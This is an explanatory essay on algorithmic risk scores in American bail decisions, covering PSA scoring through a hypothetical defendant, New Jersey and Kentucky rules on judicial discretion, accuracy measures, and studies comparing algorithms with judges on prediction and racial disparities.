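# Algorithmic advice in bail decisions: what it changes and why judges keep the last word

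## Bail decisions and the advice judges receive

In American criminal procedure, bail is the set of terms on which a court releases an arrested person until trial. A judge or a lower judicial officer sets those terms shortly after the arrest, long before any court has weighed the evidence. The decision depends largely on a forecast of pretrial misconduct, which means missing a court date or being arrested again while on release. Many courts now give the judge that forecast as a computed risk score, often with a recommendation that the judge can follow or reject. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, dates Kentucky's first risk scores to 1976. A newer tool is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which the foundation Arnold Ventures paid researchers to build. Dozens of American jurisdictions now use it, according to Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*.

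### What the judge decides

*An Act concerning court administration* (New Jersey Legislature, 2014), the state's bail statute, ranks a judge's options from least to most restrictive. The first is release on own recognizance, in which the defendant goes home on a promise to return and deposits no money. If the judge doubts that this will bring the defendant back and keep other people safe, the next option is release on conditions, such as a curfew, regular reporting, treatment or electronic monitoring. The judge must choose the least restrictive set of conditions that will work. The next option is cash bail, money that the defendant must deposit with the court to get out. Judges may use it only to secure attendance at court, never to keep someone in jail. The last option is detention, which requires a motion from the prosecutor, a hearing at which the defendant has a lawyer and, unless the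 charge carries a presumption of detention, clear and convincing evidence that no less restrictive option would work. The judge must make the release decision within 48 hours of the defendant's arrival in jail.

Other places offer fewer options. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a court commissioner chooses between cash bail and a "signature bond", the local name for release on one's own recognizance, and may add conditions such as check-ins. Judges in Utah choose among release on one's own recognizance, low cash bail, high cash bail, and remand, which means jail without the option of paying bail.

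Judges make the first bail decision with very little information. In the Utah counties that Imai and colleagues studied, there is no hearing for this decision, and no one speaks for the defendant or the prosecution. The judge logs into an online system and reads the charges, a sworn statement of a paragraph or two from the arresting officer, and the results of any criminal-history search the judge chooses to run.

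A defendant released on own recognizance can go back to work the next day, while one who is given cash bail and can't pay it stays in jail. McKay describes the case of Keith White, whom police in Fayette County, Kentucky, arrested in August 2018 on drug, traffic and gun charges. The judge set bail at $7,500, White could not pay, and he spent the next 83 days in jail. McKay notes that people can lose their jobs after even a few days in jail, and that people in jail are more likely to plead guilty. Kentucky does credit most defendants with $100 toward bail for each day in jail, under section 431.066 of its statutes, which FindLaw (2025) reprints, but not those whom the court finds to be a flight risk or a danger. At that rate, it takes 75 days to cover a $7,500 bail.

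Some places have stopped using cash bail for minor charges. Nguyen (2026), in *Harris County’s cashless bail policy for misdemeanors upheld*, reported in October that such a policy had survived a challenge in Texas. The policy comes from a 2019 settlement, which followed a finding that the county's cash bail system worsened poverty and did not "meaningfully" promote public safety.

In this research, "release" nearly always means that the judge did not require cash bail. Imai and colleagues point out that the person may still stay in jail because of another case, an immigration hold or a need for detoxification.

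### Nine factors, two scores and a flag

The police arrest Martin, a hypothetical 22-year-old defendant, for stealing a laptop. He is already awaiting trial on an earlier charge. He has one misdemeanour conviction, for a non-violent offence, and has never served a sentence. Last year he missed a court date.

Pretrial staff can score Martin without meeting him. Arizona Courts' *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022) restricts them to administrative records of adult cases and rules out anything the person reports in an interview. Kentucky's 2011 tool, by contrast, included questions about a verified address, means of support and a history of drug or alcohol abuse. Martin gets the following points on the PSA's nine factors under the scheme in Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020). A dash means the factor does not count toward that outcome.

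| Factor | Martin | Missed court date | New arrest | New violent arrest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Age at arrest | 22 | – | 2 | – |
| 2. Current violent offence | No | – | – | 0 |
| 3. Charge pending at arrest | Yes | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 4. Prior misdemeanour conviction | Yes | – | 1 | – |
| 5. Prior felony conviction | No | – | 0 | – |
| Either kind of conviction (4 or 5) | Yes | 1 | – | 1 |
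| 6. Prior violent conviction | None | – | 0 | 0 |
| 7. Missed court date, past two years | One | 2 | 1 | – |
| 8. Missed court date, older | No | 0 | – | – |
| 9. Prior sentence to incarceration | No | – | 0 | – |
| **Total points** | | **4** | **7** | **2** |
| **Result** | | **4 out of 6** | **5 out of 6** | **No flag** |

The last step converts points into two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest, and a yes-or-no violence flag, which is triggered at four points. The weights are whole numbers so that a clerk can add them. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, they appear to be rounded results from a logistic regression, a standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes. Most deployed tools resemble this old-fashioned actuarial arithmetic more than machine learning.

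Small facts can change the scores. If the police had arrested Martin after his 23rd birthday, he would have 5 points toward his new-arrest score instead of 7, and that score would be 4. The scoring uses his age on the day of the arrest, not at the time of the theft. His missed court date counts if the court responded to it, for instance by issuing a warrant, and it still counts if the court later dismissed that case.

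### From scores to a recommendation

The table does not include a recommendation for Martin. That comes from a second step, which the PSA's developers left to each jurisdiction. Each uses a decision-making framework, a local table that turns scores into a recommendation. The scores are the same everywhere, but the framework reflects state law, local resources and local views about how much risk is too much. Judges get the scores and the recommendation on one printout, together with the answers behind the scores, and can easily read the whole sheet as a single finding.

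New Jersey Courts' *Pretrial Release Recommendation Decision Making Framework (DMF)* (2024) sets out twelve steps. Several depend only on the charge. A murder charge, for example, leads directly to "No Release Recommended". So does a score of 6 on either scale, or a violence flag combined with a violent charge. None of these rules applies to Martin, so he reaches the matrix at step nine. With his scores of 4 for missing court and 5 for a new arrest, the recommended outcome is release at monitoring level 3, which requires one phone call and one face-to-face meeting every two weeks. At 23 he would have got level 2. With a second missed court date in the past two years, he would have got level 3 plus home detention or electronic monitoring.

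If the police had arrested Martin, with the same record, for carrying a handgun without a permit, the framework would have moved him up one level, to home detention or electronic monitoring. If the weapon had been an assault firearm, the recommendation would have been no release. His scores would stay at 4 and 5 in both cases because the PSA has no factor for possessing a gun. The rule about assault firearms comes from a June 2022 statute that requires pretrial staff to recommend no release for certain gun offences, as a directive from New Jersey Courts (2022) explains. The rule may be sensible, but it is a policy about guns, and a judge who took it as a forecast about Martin would be mistaken.

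The recommendation also depends on the jurisdiction. A matrix from the City of New Orleans puts Martin's pair of scores at level four of five and adds one level for a violence flag. New Jersey would recommend against release if a defendant had that flag and faced a violent charge.

The organisation that supports courts in using the PSA, Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, now opposes frameworks of this kind. Its *Responsible Use of the PSA* urges courts to replace them with a "release conditions matrix", which judges use only after they have decided on release. The matrix should contain no recommendation of detention or cash bail, no automatic increase for a serious charge, and no orange or red cells, which the organisation thinks alarm judges needlessly. It objects to automatic increases on scientific grounds, because they undermine the research behind the scores, and on legal grounds,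 because the decision should be about the individual. New Jersey's framework of November 2024 still has the automatic increases, the recommendations against release and the red cells.

The recommendation can also change while the forecast stays the same. In 2011, Kentucky's legislature attached a recommendation of no cash bail to risk categories that judges were already receiving, and judges' decisions changed.

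### How far the advice binds

Discretion, the judge's legal power to depart from the tool's recommendation, varies in degree and is widest where the advice is only guidance. Griffin and colleagues describe Dane County's recommendation as non-binding. For Nevada and Sierra counties, a California Courts document (2024) describes the local matrix as a guide for the judicial officer and excludes detention from it, because eligibility for detention depends on statute and court rules. Under these terms, which rest on local policy, a judge may disregard the advice without giving a reason.

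Kentucky goes a step further. Under section 431.066, a court deciding on bail "shall consider" the risk assessment, along with other factors listed in the statutes. The section does not require judges to explain a decision that goes against the score, although they must give written reasons for refusing the daily jail credit. A bill drafted in December 2025, the Kentucky General Assembly's *An Act relating to pretrial release* (2025), would have had a pretrial officer release most low-risk and moderate-risk defendants facing a range of lesser charges, without a judge's decision. It would also have abolished the jail credit, but the section's heading in the Kentucky General Assembly's *Kentucky Revised Statutes* (2026), updated in August, still mentions the credit, so the older rule seems to stand.

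In New Jersey, the judge must consider the assessment. If the court's order is "contrary to a recommendation" on the method or conditions of release, the court must explain why in the release document, according to the text in Justia's *2021 New Jersey Revised Statutes* (2021). The Supreme Court of New Jersey enforced this requirement in *State v. Baker* (2017), where a trial judge had departed from a recommendation of detention without writing down why. It sent the case back for the missing reasons.

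Another appeal from New Jersey shows why written reasons are useful. The trial judge rejected a recommendation of detention and seems to have given weight to the defendant's low scores. Neither score took into account the several years he had spent in a juvenile facility. The appellate opinion, which New Jersey Courts published, faulted the judge for not explaining the departure from the recommendation. Without written reasons, the appeal court could not tell why the judge had preferred the scores to the recommendation.

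Under all of these rules, judges can still override the recommendation, whether to be stricter or more lenient. But a duty to give reasons makes an override more work and easier to attack on appeal.

### How accurate the scores are

The share of correct predictions is a misleading measure when misconduct is rare. If fewer than 5% of defendants reoffend, a tool that predicts nobody will reoffend is right more than 95% of the time but useless for telling defendants apart. Researchers therefore mostly report the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the chance that the tool gave a higher score to a randomly chosen released defendant who went on to commit misconduct than to a randomly chosen one who did not, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1.

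Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues (2021), in *Predictive Validity of Pretrial Risk Assessments*, reviewed 11 studies of six pretrial tools, including the PSA. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the AUCs ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. This means that in 64 to 73 of every 100 pairs made up of one defendant who had the predicted outcome and one who didn't, the tools gave the first defendant the higher risk score. If scores in both groups followed bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.64 would put the two averages about half a standard deviation apart, and the curves would mostly overlap.

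The R Street Institute's *Tools for Safe and Smart Bail System Changes* gives the usual labels for AUC scores, under which 0.64 to 0.70 is "good" and 0.71 or above is "excellent". The Pretrial Justice Institute's *The Case Against Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (2020) cites the PSA's score of 0.644 for missed court dates and calls such tools "very weak guesses about the future". The labels are a convention, while the critics are asking whether a ranking of this quality can justify taking away someone's liberty. A court deciding whether to adopt a tool would learn more from comparing its forecasts with the judge's unaided ones, but the tool's AUC alone cannot provide that comparison.

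An AUC also does not show how likely misconduct is. A tool that doubled every defendant's predicted risk would rank people as before and keep its AUC. Calibration measures whether the predicted risks match actual rates of misconduct. If a tool is well calibrated, about 10% of people with a predicted risk of 10% commit misconduct. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that few validation studies report calibration. A court may also lack local figures. Tuolumne County (2024), in California, took the success percentages in its matrix from the places where researchers developed and validated the PSA, for use until local data became available. Using figures from elsewhere could matter because tools do not perform equally everywhere. In Dane County, for example, the share of defendants who missed court rose only modestly from the lowest PSA scores to the highest.

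All these figures have a gap, known as selective labels. The records show behaviour on release only for defendants whom judges released. They cannot show directly how detained defendants, whom judges thought most dangerous or least reliable, would have behaved.

The same gap affects what judges learn from their own decisions. If a judge releases someone who then commits misconduct (a false negative), the mistake becomes known and newspapers may report it. But if a judge restricts someone who would have behaved well (a false positive), nobody can observe the mistake. McKay suggests that this imbalance may make decision-makers harsher.

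### Where to draw the line

Suppose a perfectly calibrated tool puts Martin's risk of misconduct at 40%. Whether the judge should restrict him, with cash bail or detention, depends on how bad it is to restrict someone needlessly compared with releasing someone who then commits misconduct.

Let a false negative cost 1 and a false positive cost *L*, and let *p* be the predicted risk of misconduct if the judge releases the defendant. Releasing him has an expected cost of *p* × 1. Restricting him has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *L*, since restriction is a mistake only if he would have behaved. Restriction is the cheaper choice when

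*p* > (1 − *p*) × *L*, which rearranges to *p* > *L* / (1 + *L*).

A judge who thinks the two mistakes equally bad has *L* = 1 and should restrict above 50%. One who thinks a needless restriction three times as bad as a missed offence has *L* = 3 and should restrict above 75%. Both would release Martin. The formula can also be used to work out the *L* that a given cut-off implies. A framework that restricts everyone above 20% implies *L* = 0.25, which means it treats one missed offence as being as bad as four needless restrictions. *L* can also vary by outcome, because failing to prevent a missed court date is very different from failing to prevent a violent assault.

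No dataset contains the right value of *L*. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the choice of threshold normative, not empirical, and the formula separates the two kinds of question. An error in *p* can be statistical bias, a systematic gap between predicted and actual outcomes that data can in principle reveal. For example, a tool may overstate the risk that women pose. An error in *L* is a form of normative bias, which outcome records alone cannot reveal because it is a fault in what a decision aims at, counts or weighs, such as giving no weight to a poor defendant's lost job.

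The derivation assumes that restriction prevents the misconduct, which is a large simplification. The assumption is nearly true for detention while it lasts, at least for the outcomes the tools predict, since a person in jail cannot skip court or be arrested on the street. It is doubtful for cash bail. Griffin and colleagues estimated that only about 5% of arrested people in Dane County would commit misconduct on a signature bond but refrain under, for example, a low cash bail. The rest would act the same way whatever the commissioner decided.

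If restriction prevents only a share *e* of the misconduct that would otherwise happen, its benefit falls from *p* to *e* × *p*, and the threshold rises to *L* / (*L* + *e*). For a judge who thinks the two mistakes are equally bad (*L* = 1), the threshold rises from 50% to 67% if restriction prevents half the misconduct. Dane County's figures suggest that it prevents much less than half. About 28% of defendants there had a new arrest before their cases ended, so if 5% of defendants were deterrable, *e* would be below 0.2 and the same judge's threshold would be above 80%.

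Imai and colleagues base their whole criticism of risk scores on this point. They sort defendants by what each would do with and without cash bail. Some would not offend in either case, some would offend in both, and some would offend only without cash bail. Others may offend only because of cash bail, a group the researchers call "backlash". A risk score predicts only what happens without cash bail, so it gives a high number both to defendants whom cash bail would stop and to those who would offend either way.

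## Algorithms compared with judges in past court records

Whether judges need a risk score depends on how well they predict without one. In 1977 and 1978, judges in Essex County, New Jersey, wrote down how likely each of 960 defendants was to reoffend. Twenty years later, the correlation between these predictions and what the defendants had done was about 0.2, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021) cite this result in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*, along with evidence that things unrelated to a case affect judges' decisions. For example, sentences in Louisiana are about 6% longer after the state university's football team unexpectedly loses. In New York City, the most lenient fifth of judges release defendants before trial at a rate nearly 25 percentage points higher than the strictest fifth.

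A formula treats the same facts the same way every day. The best-known evidence that it can also predict better than judges comes from Kleinberg, Lakkaraju, Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2018). *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* uses New York City's records to simulate what would have happened if an algorithm had chosen whom to jail.

The researchers trained their model to predict missed court dates, because New York law requires judges to base bail on the defendant's likely return to court. The model used information that the judge has at the hearing, such as the current charge and the criminal record, but not race. It is gradient-boosted, meaning it combines many small decision trees. Each tree sorts defendants with a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether they have missed court before, and assigns a prediction to each resulting group. After the first tree, each one is trained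 to predict the errors left by those before it. Because each question in a tree depends on the earlier answers, the model can capture combinations that the PSA's fixed points cannot, for instance that an old conviction is a stronger predictor of missed court dates at one age than at another.

### Using strict and lenient judges

The researchers comparing the model with judges had to deal with selective labels, meaning that there is no record of how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. Released defendants of the same age, with the same charge and record, can't safely stand in for them, because the judge may have decided whom to release based on something noticed in court.

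The leniency method avoids this problem by using the differences between judges. New York assigns judges to defendants almost at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants on average. Suppose two judges see 100 defendants each. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 15 miss court, and the strict judge releases 70, of whom 10 miss court. By jailing 20 more people, the strict judge prevents five missed court dates.

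Suppose the model now jails the 20 defendants with the highest predicted risk among the 90 the lenient judge released. The release rate is 70% either way, but if eight of those 20 were among the 15 who missed court, seven people miss court instead of ten. This comparison requires no guesses about how defendants would have behaved, because the model jails only people whose behaviour on release is already on record. According to Ludwig and Mullainathan, such exercises confirm that algorithms can predict risk much more accurately than judges.

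The method can add detentions to a lenient judge's decisions but cannot add releases. The model's results also depend partly on the lenient judge's own choices. In the example, that judge had already jailed the ten people who seemed most worrying, perhaps for reasons that no database contains. If lenient judges are better than strict ones at spotting such people, the comparison wrongly attributes their skill to the model.

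### Fewer missed court dates, or fewer people in jail

The study's headline figures come from a larger simulation that re-ranks all defendants by predicted risk and releases the safest first. If releases stop at the judges' own jailing rate, "crime" falls by up to 24.7%. If releases continue until the crime rate matches the judges', the simulation jails up to 41.9% fewer defendants. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein reports both figures in *Overcoming Cognitive Bias with Algorithms* (2023), a lecture on the Blog of the APA.

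The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Policy Digest Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* makes clear that the 24.7% refers to missed court dates, so the word "crime" is misleading here. Arrests are a separate outcome, and Kleinberg and colleagues report that every category of crime, including violent crime, also fell in their simulations.

Re-ranking everyone takes more guesswork than the leniency method. Re-ranking releases some defendants whom judges jailed, so their behaviour has to be estimated from that of similar defendants who were released. If the jailed defendants were riskier in ways the records don't show, the estimate is too favourable, and the true effects could be smaller than the "up to" figures in both results.

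Strict judges did especially badly. Sunstein explains that they were also strict with lower-risk defendants, rather than jailing the same high-risk people as a lenient judge and then the next riskiest. If the strictest judges had chosen by predicted risk, they could have jailed the same number of people and prevented 75.8% more crime, or prevented the same amount of crime while jailing only 48.2% as many people.

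### What happened to racial disparities

A model that leaves out race can still affect racial groups differently, because age and criminal record can be correlated with race. When set to jail as many people as the judges did, the model would have jailed 32% of Black defendants and 24% of Hispanic defendants. In *Algorithms, Correcting Biases* (2019), a post on the Oxford Law Blogs, Sunstein describes these rates as close to the judges' own. At that setting, the model would have reduced missed court dates and left racial disparities about the same.

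In one variation of the release rule, the researchers required that Black and Hispanic defendants make up no larger a share of the people in jail than of all defendants. This reduced the gain only slightly.

| Simulated rule | People jailed, compared with judges | Missed court dates, compared with judges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rank by predicted risk, keep the judges' jailing rate | Same number | 24.7% fewer |
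| The same, with the limit on Black and Hispanic defendants' share of the jailed | Same number | 23.0% fewer |
| Rank by predicted risk, keep the judges' rate of missed court dates | 41.9% fewer overall, 40.8% fewer Black defendants, 44.6% fewer Hispanic defendants | Same rate |

In the last row, far fewer Black defendants are jailed, but their number falls by a slightly smaller percentage than the total, so their share of the jail population would rise a little. Choosing among these rules is a policy decision. Sunstein argues that a model lets officials see the trade-offs of each rule before choosing, which is hard to do with the unspoken habits of many separate judges.

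### The riskiest defendants and the current charge

Judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1%. Of those released, 56.3% missed court and 62.7% were rearrested. These are recorded outcomes, so they don't depend on guesses about what jailed defendants would have done. They also show how limited the model's forecasts are. Even in this group, nearly 44% of released defendants did not miss court, and the model could not pick them out. Sunstein says that when algorithms beat people, they usually do so by a modest margin.

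Sunstein attributes much of the judges' trouble with risky defendants to giving the current charge too much weight. Judges treat a high-risk defendant as low-risk if the charge is minor, and a low-risk defendant as high-risk if the charge is serious. A judge could make the first error with Martin, the hypothetical laptop thief, because his charge is minor but he is 22, has another case pending and missed a court date last year. Sunstein calls the pattern "current offense bias". In the article behind his 2019 post, he describes it as related to availability bias, the habit of judging something likely because examples come easily to mind. He also notes that Kleinberg and colleagues gave the matter only "two brief sentences", which is a slim basis for naming a bias.

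More recent figures from New York City fit the same pattern. Since late 2019, the city's judges have received recommendations from the Release Assessment, which predicts court attendance. Goh, Rempel and Weill (2025), in *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment*, examined 251,917 arraignments, or first court appearances, from 2021 to 2023. The tool recommended release on their own recognizance for 79% of people charged with a violent felony and 92% of those charged with a misdemeanour. Judges followed that recommendation in 83% of misdemeanour cases but only 30% of violent felony cases. Yet research on the tool, and on court attendance elsewhere in the state, found that people facing a violent felony charge were no more likely to miss court.

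Of the released people whom the tool had recommended for release, 90% came to every court date, but this doesn't directly show how many of the people jailed against the recommendation would have done the same. New York judges may not set bail because they think someone is dangerous, but since 2022 they have had to consider, in every case, whether the alleged crime caused "serious harm" and whether the defendant has a history of using or possessing guns. So a judge who jails more people on violent charges may be overestimating the risk that they will miss court, or may be responding to those requirements.

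The recommendation can also bring the charge back into the decision. *Pretrial Decision-Making Matrices* found that local decision-making frameworks gave more weight to the current charge than to the risk score. New Jersey's automatic increases are one example. If judges are wrong to weigh the charge so heavily, such a framework repeats their mistake in its official recommendations.

Some influences on judges can't be defended in this way. In a separate study that Sunstein describes, Ludwig and Mullainathan found that a defendant's mugshot helps predict the judge's decision even after controlling for race, skin colour and demographics. Judges were more likely to release people who looked well groomed or had wider or puffier faces, although no bail statute mentions grooming or face shape.

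### Other aims and private knowledge

Judges who depart from a model's ranking may be pursuing aims that the model doesn't account for. Ludwig and Mullainathan call the resulting error "omitted payoff bias", in which the algorithm looks better because the researcher scores only one of the things the judge cares about. They consider this a serious problem at sentencing, where remorse and just deserts count, but less serious before trial, where the law gives judges a narrower task. Kleinberg and colleagues also checked their model against other aims judges might plausibly have, including preventing rearrest, preventing violence and limiting racial disparities, and it did better than the judges on each. This answers the objection well for recorded outcomes, but not for concerns missing from the records, such as who would look after a defendant's children.

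Judges may also know things that the data omit. The leniency method partly answers this objection, but only by treating judges as interchangeable. Kleinberg and colleagues pooled the decisions of all the city's judges, so, as the economist Ashesh Rambachan points out, their conclusions depend on every judge having the same priorities and equally good private information. Rambachan's *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (2024) instead tests judges one at a time and allows their priorities and private information to differ.

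In the 2022 version of the paper, Rambachan first shows that no amount of data could prove a judge predicts badly if any characteristic of a defendant might affect how much the judge minds jailing that person, or if there are no limits on what jailed defendants would have done if released. Some combination of priorities and private knowledge could then justify any pattern of decisions. Rambachan therefore needs two assumptions to test for such errors.

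One is about the judge's priorities. The researcher lists the characteristics that may change how a judge weighs jail against a missed court date. If the list contains only race, the judge may be harsher toward one race but must use everything else, such as past missed court dates, only to estimate risk. The judge then has a single risk cut-off for each race, releasing people below it and jailing people above it. Private knowledge can move a defendant across the cut-off, but the released defendants should still, on average, be below it and the jailed ones above it.

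The other assumption again uses the near-random assignment of judges, here to limit how many jailed defendants could have missed court if released. Suppose a lenient judge sees 100 defendants and releases 90, nine of whom miss court. Even if all ten jailed defendants would have missed court too, the total could not exceed 19. A stricter judge sees 100 similar defendants and releases 60, five of whom miss court. The same limit of 19 applies, so at most 14 of the 40 defendants this judge jailed, or 35%, would have missed court.

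Now compare groups. Let *R*(*g*) be the share of the judge's released defendants in group *g* who missed court, and let *U*(*h*) be the highest possible share among the jailed defendants in group *h*. If the judge predicts accurately, then for any two groups of the same race

*R*(*g*) ≤ *U*(*h*).

If the strict judge in the example released people from another group who missed court 45% of the time, the condition would fail, because 45% is more than 35%. The judge would have released people who were riskier than some of those in jail could have been. Neither private knowledge nor any priorities that the first assumption allows could justify this.

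At least 20% of New York's judges between 2008 and 2013 failed in this way. The other 80% may not predict well either, because the test catches only errors too large for the most generous reading of the missing data to explain. The errors were concentrated among defendants with very high or very low predicted risk. Rambachan found that judges see these two groups as more alike than they are. This is consistent with current offense bias, since a judge who focuses mostly on the charge will give too little weight to whatever else separates safe defendants from risky ones.

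Courthouse News quotes the published paper for the 20% figure and for a finding that the decisions of at least 32% of judges are "inconsistent with expected utility maximization". That means these judges' decisions do not fit the model of someone who weighs the downsides of jail and misconduct and picks the better option on average. The 20% figure is the share of judges who systematically mispredict misconduct from the defendant's characteristics. The article wrongly suggests it means that an algorithm would be 20% more accurate.

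The assumption about priorities is the weak point. If a judge thinks a missed court date matters more in a violent case, the charge belongs on the list of things that affect priorities. If it is left off, the test could count a value judgment as a bad forecast. Rambachan reports that the result holds under a range of such lists. The University of Chicago Crime Lab (2024) applies the same test to the city's records and also treats judges' own preferences and unrecorded information as the main rival explanations for apparent mistakes.

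Rambachan's simulations support a smaller role for algorithms than the headline figures from Kleinberg and colleagues might suggest. He measures success as a weighted average of the jailing rate and the rate of missed court dates, and assumes the worst about the missing data. For judges who made systematic mistakes, letting an algorithm decide only the very high-risk and very low-risk cases never did worse than the existing system and did up to 20% better. Replacing those judges completely had mixed results, and under some weightings it made outcomes up to 25% worse. A model can correct judges' mistakes in extreme cases and still be a poor replacement for them in ordinary ones.

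### Racial discrimination by the same city's judges

The case for correcting judges concerns racial discrimination as well as accuracy. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) examines whether New York City's judges treat white and Black defendants differently when the two are equally likely to commit pretrial misconduct. The paper uses the term disparate impact for such a difference. The term comes from American discrimination law and concerns the effect of a practice, whatever its intent. In the leading case, *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled that a company could not require a high school diploma because the requirement shut out Black workers and had little to do with the job.

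Judges release white defendants at a rate 6.8 percentage points higher than Black defendants, but that gap alone does not prove discrimination, because the groups may differ in risk. Adjusting for criminal record and charge can hide discrimination, since a judge may discriminate by relying on those facts. Arnold and colleagues instead compare release rates for white and Black defendants who would behave the same way if released. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 white defendants, and 16 of those released commit misconduct. If 25 of the 100 would have committed misconduct had all been released, the judge released 16 of those 25 (64%) and 64 of the 75 who would not have (85%). The same calculation for Black defendants gives two rates to compare with these.

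Court records supply every number in the sum except the 25, which could be observed directly only if some judge released everyone, and none does. The researchers therefore look at how misconduct changes from stricter to more lenient judges and extend the trend to a release rate of 100%. *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (2025), which reanalyses the same data, treats measuring disparate impact as equivalent to finding out how defendants of each race would have behaved if all had been released. The estimate thus depends on an extrapolation, though Arnold and colleagues found much the same result with several ways of drawing the trend.

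By the researchers' most conservative estimate, disparate impact accounts for 4.2 of the 6.8 points, or 62%, and differences in misconduct risk account for the rest. About 87% of judges made decisions with some disparate impact. The impact was larger among stricter judges and those who saw fewer Black defendants, and smaller among newly appointed judges. Adjusting for criminal record and type of crime reduced the estimate by only 0.7 points.

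A further model, which needs stronger assumptions, points to two causes. One is racial bias, where judges hold Black defendants to a stricter standard or believe inaccurate stereotypes about them. The other is statistical discrimination, where judges use race as a clue to risk. An earlier study by Arnold, Dobbie and Yang, summarised by Ludwig and Mullainathan, looked at borderline cases. Among defendants with similar chances of release, Black defendants were rearrested less often than white ones, as one would expect if judges required Black defendants to look safer before releasing them.

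None of this shows that an algorithm would discriminate less. Ludwig and Mullainathan report that the PSA is miscalibrated by race in Kentucky, where Black and white defendants with the same score have different crime rates. The error favours white defendants at some scores and Black defendants at others. An algorithm is also not the only remedy. In simulations by Arnold and colleagues, release quotas by race for the most discriminatory judges cut the average disparate impact by 36%, and quotas for all judges nearly eliminated it. Such quotas would raise legal and moral problems, but judges would still choose whom to release.

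### Arrests as a measure of crime

An arrest reflects the conduct of the police as well as the defendant. If officers patrol Black neighbourhoods more heavily, Black defendants on release will have more arrests for the same behaviour. A model trained on those arrests will overstate their risk, and a comparison that counts arrests will score the error as accuracy. Ludwig and Mullainathan imagine a city in which half of all arrests of minority residents are false and none of the arrests of white residents are. A model without access to race must treat every past arrest as equally informative. A model that includes race could learn that a past arrest predicts less about a minority defendant, provided that the outcome it is trained to predict is measured without the same bias.

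Kleinberg and colleagues have a fairly good reply, since their main outcome is missed court dates, which the court observes directly. They also found reductions in violent crime. According to New America's *Designing Equitable Algorithms for Criminal Justice Reform*, arrests for violence seem less prone to racial bias than drug arrests, but many jurisdictions still use tools that predict arrest for any offence, including petty street crime. The objection is stronger against those tools than against the New York simulation.

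Biased arrests would also affect the discrimination estimate. Arnold and colleagues count both missed court dates and new arrests as misconduct, and they don't adjust those figures for any effects of policing. If policing inflates Black defendants' measured risk, some of the 2.6 points they attribute to risk are due to discrimination at an earlier stage.

### An algorithm that decides and a tool that advises

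In all these simulations, the algorithm makes the final decision. It ranks the defendants, and everyone below a cutoff is released. No American court that gives judges a non-binding recommendation works this way, so the 24.7% is not a forecast of what would happen if a court adopted a tool. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that a tool may outperform judges when used alone and still fail to improve their decisions when used as advice. They also describe the wider research comparing algorithms with people as mixed.

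The tools that courts use also differ from the model in the simulation. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one real use of advanced machine learning in this field, by Pennsylvania's parole board. Ludwig and Mullainathan say that many deployed tools are no more accurate than the judges they were meant to correct, and they blame poor construction. Developers often ignore selective labels and the judge's other aims, and the agencies that buy the tools can't easily tell. In Dane County's randomised trial, the PSA on its own compared poorly with a judge. The United States does not require randomised trials of risk tools before they are sold, as it does for new drugs.

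What Ludwig and Mullainathan call the override problem arises even with a well-built tool. A judge sees less past data than the algorithm but more about the person in the courtroom. Judges who use that extra information well will correct the tool's mistakes when they override it, but if they draw the wrong conclusions, the tool would do better without them, even with less information about the defendant. Comparing an algorithm with judges in past records cannot show which will happen, because those judges never saw its advice.

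New York later gave judges this kind of advice through the Release Assessment. The University of Chicago Crime Lab, where Ludwig and Mullainathan worked on the project, helped build the tool with machine learning, though judges see it as a simple weighted sum. The previous tool recommended release for 32% of Black defendants and 41% of white defendants. The new one recommended release for about 84% of each group, with almost no gap between them, but judges' decisions favoured white defendants by three percentage points.

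The gap was wider in the most serious cases. When the tool recommended releasing people charged with violent felonies on their own recognizance, judges did so for 43% of white defendants, 32% of Hispanic defendants and 26% of Black defendants, according to Goh and colleagues. After adjusting for other differences between the cases, they still found a nine-point gap between Black and white defendants. Judges also gave extra weight to criminal records and unstable housing, which the tool had already counted. But Goh and colleagues could not tell how often the judges had considered the recommendation.

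## What changed when courts introduced recommendations

To measure how advice affects judges, researchers need comparable decisions made with and without it. Kentucky provided both in June 2011, when judges began to receive a recommendation against cash bail for most defendants, based on forecasts they were already receiving. Courts often introduce scores and recommendations together, which makes it hard to tell which of the two changed judges' decisions. Because Kentucky added the recommendation later, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) measures its effect separately.

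### Kentucky before and after June 2011

After the police booked someone into a Kentucky jail, a pretrial officer interviewed the defendant, calculated a risk score and telephoned a judge within 24 hours. The judge then set bail in a few minutes. The score came from twelve yes-or-no questions, but the officer told the judge only the risk level: low for 0 to 5 points, moderate for 6 to 13 and high for 14 to 24.

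According to the points scale McKay reprints, a pending case added 7 points, and a misdemeanour conviction and an earlier missed court date added 2 each. Martin, the hypothetical laptop thief, would therefore have scored 11, a moderate risk level. If the officer had been unable to verify his address and means of support, Martin would have scored 14, a high risk level.

Kentucky's jails and prisons had filled up over the previous decade, and the legislature responded with House Bill 463, which took effect on June 8, 2011. The bill recommended release without cash bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants and made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. The risk assessment's questions, points and levels stayed the same. A judge who disagreed with a recommendation only had to give the pretrial officer a brief reason over the phone, such as "flight risk".

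The legislature was asking for far more releases without cash bail than judges had been granting. About 90% of cases scored below 14 points, but judges had granted such releases in only 32%. Albright calculates that a cutoff of 4 points would have matched existing practice.

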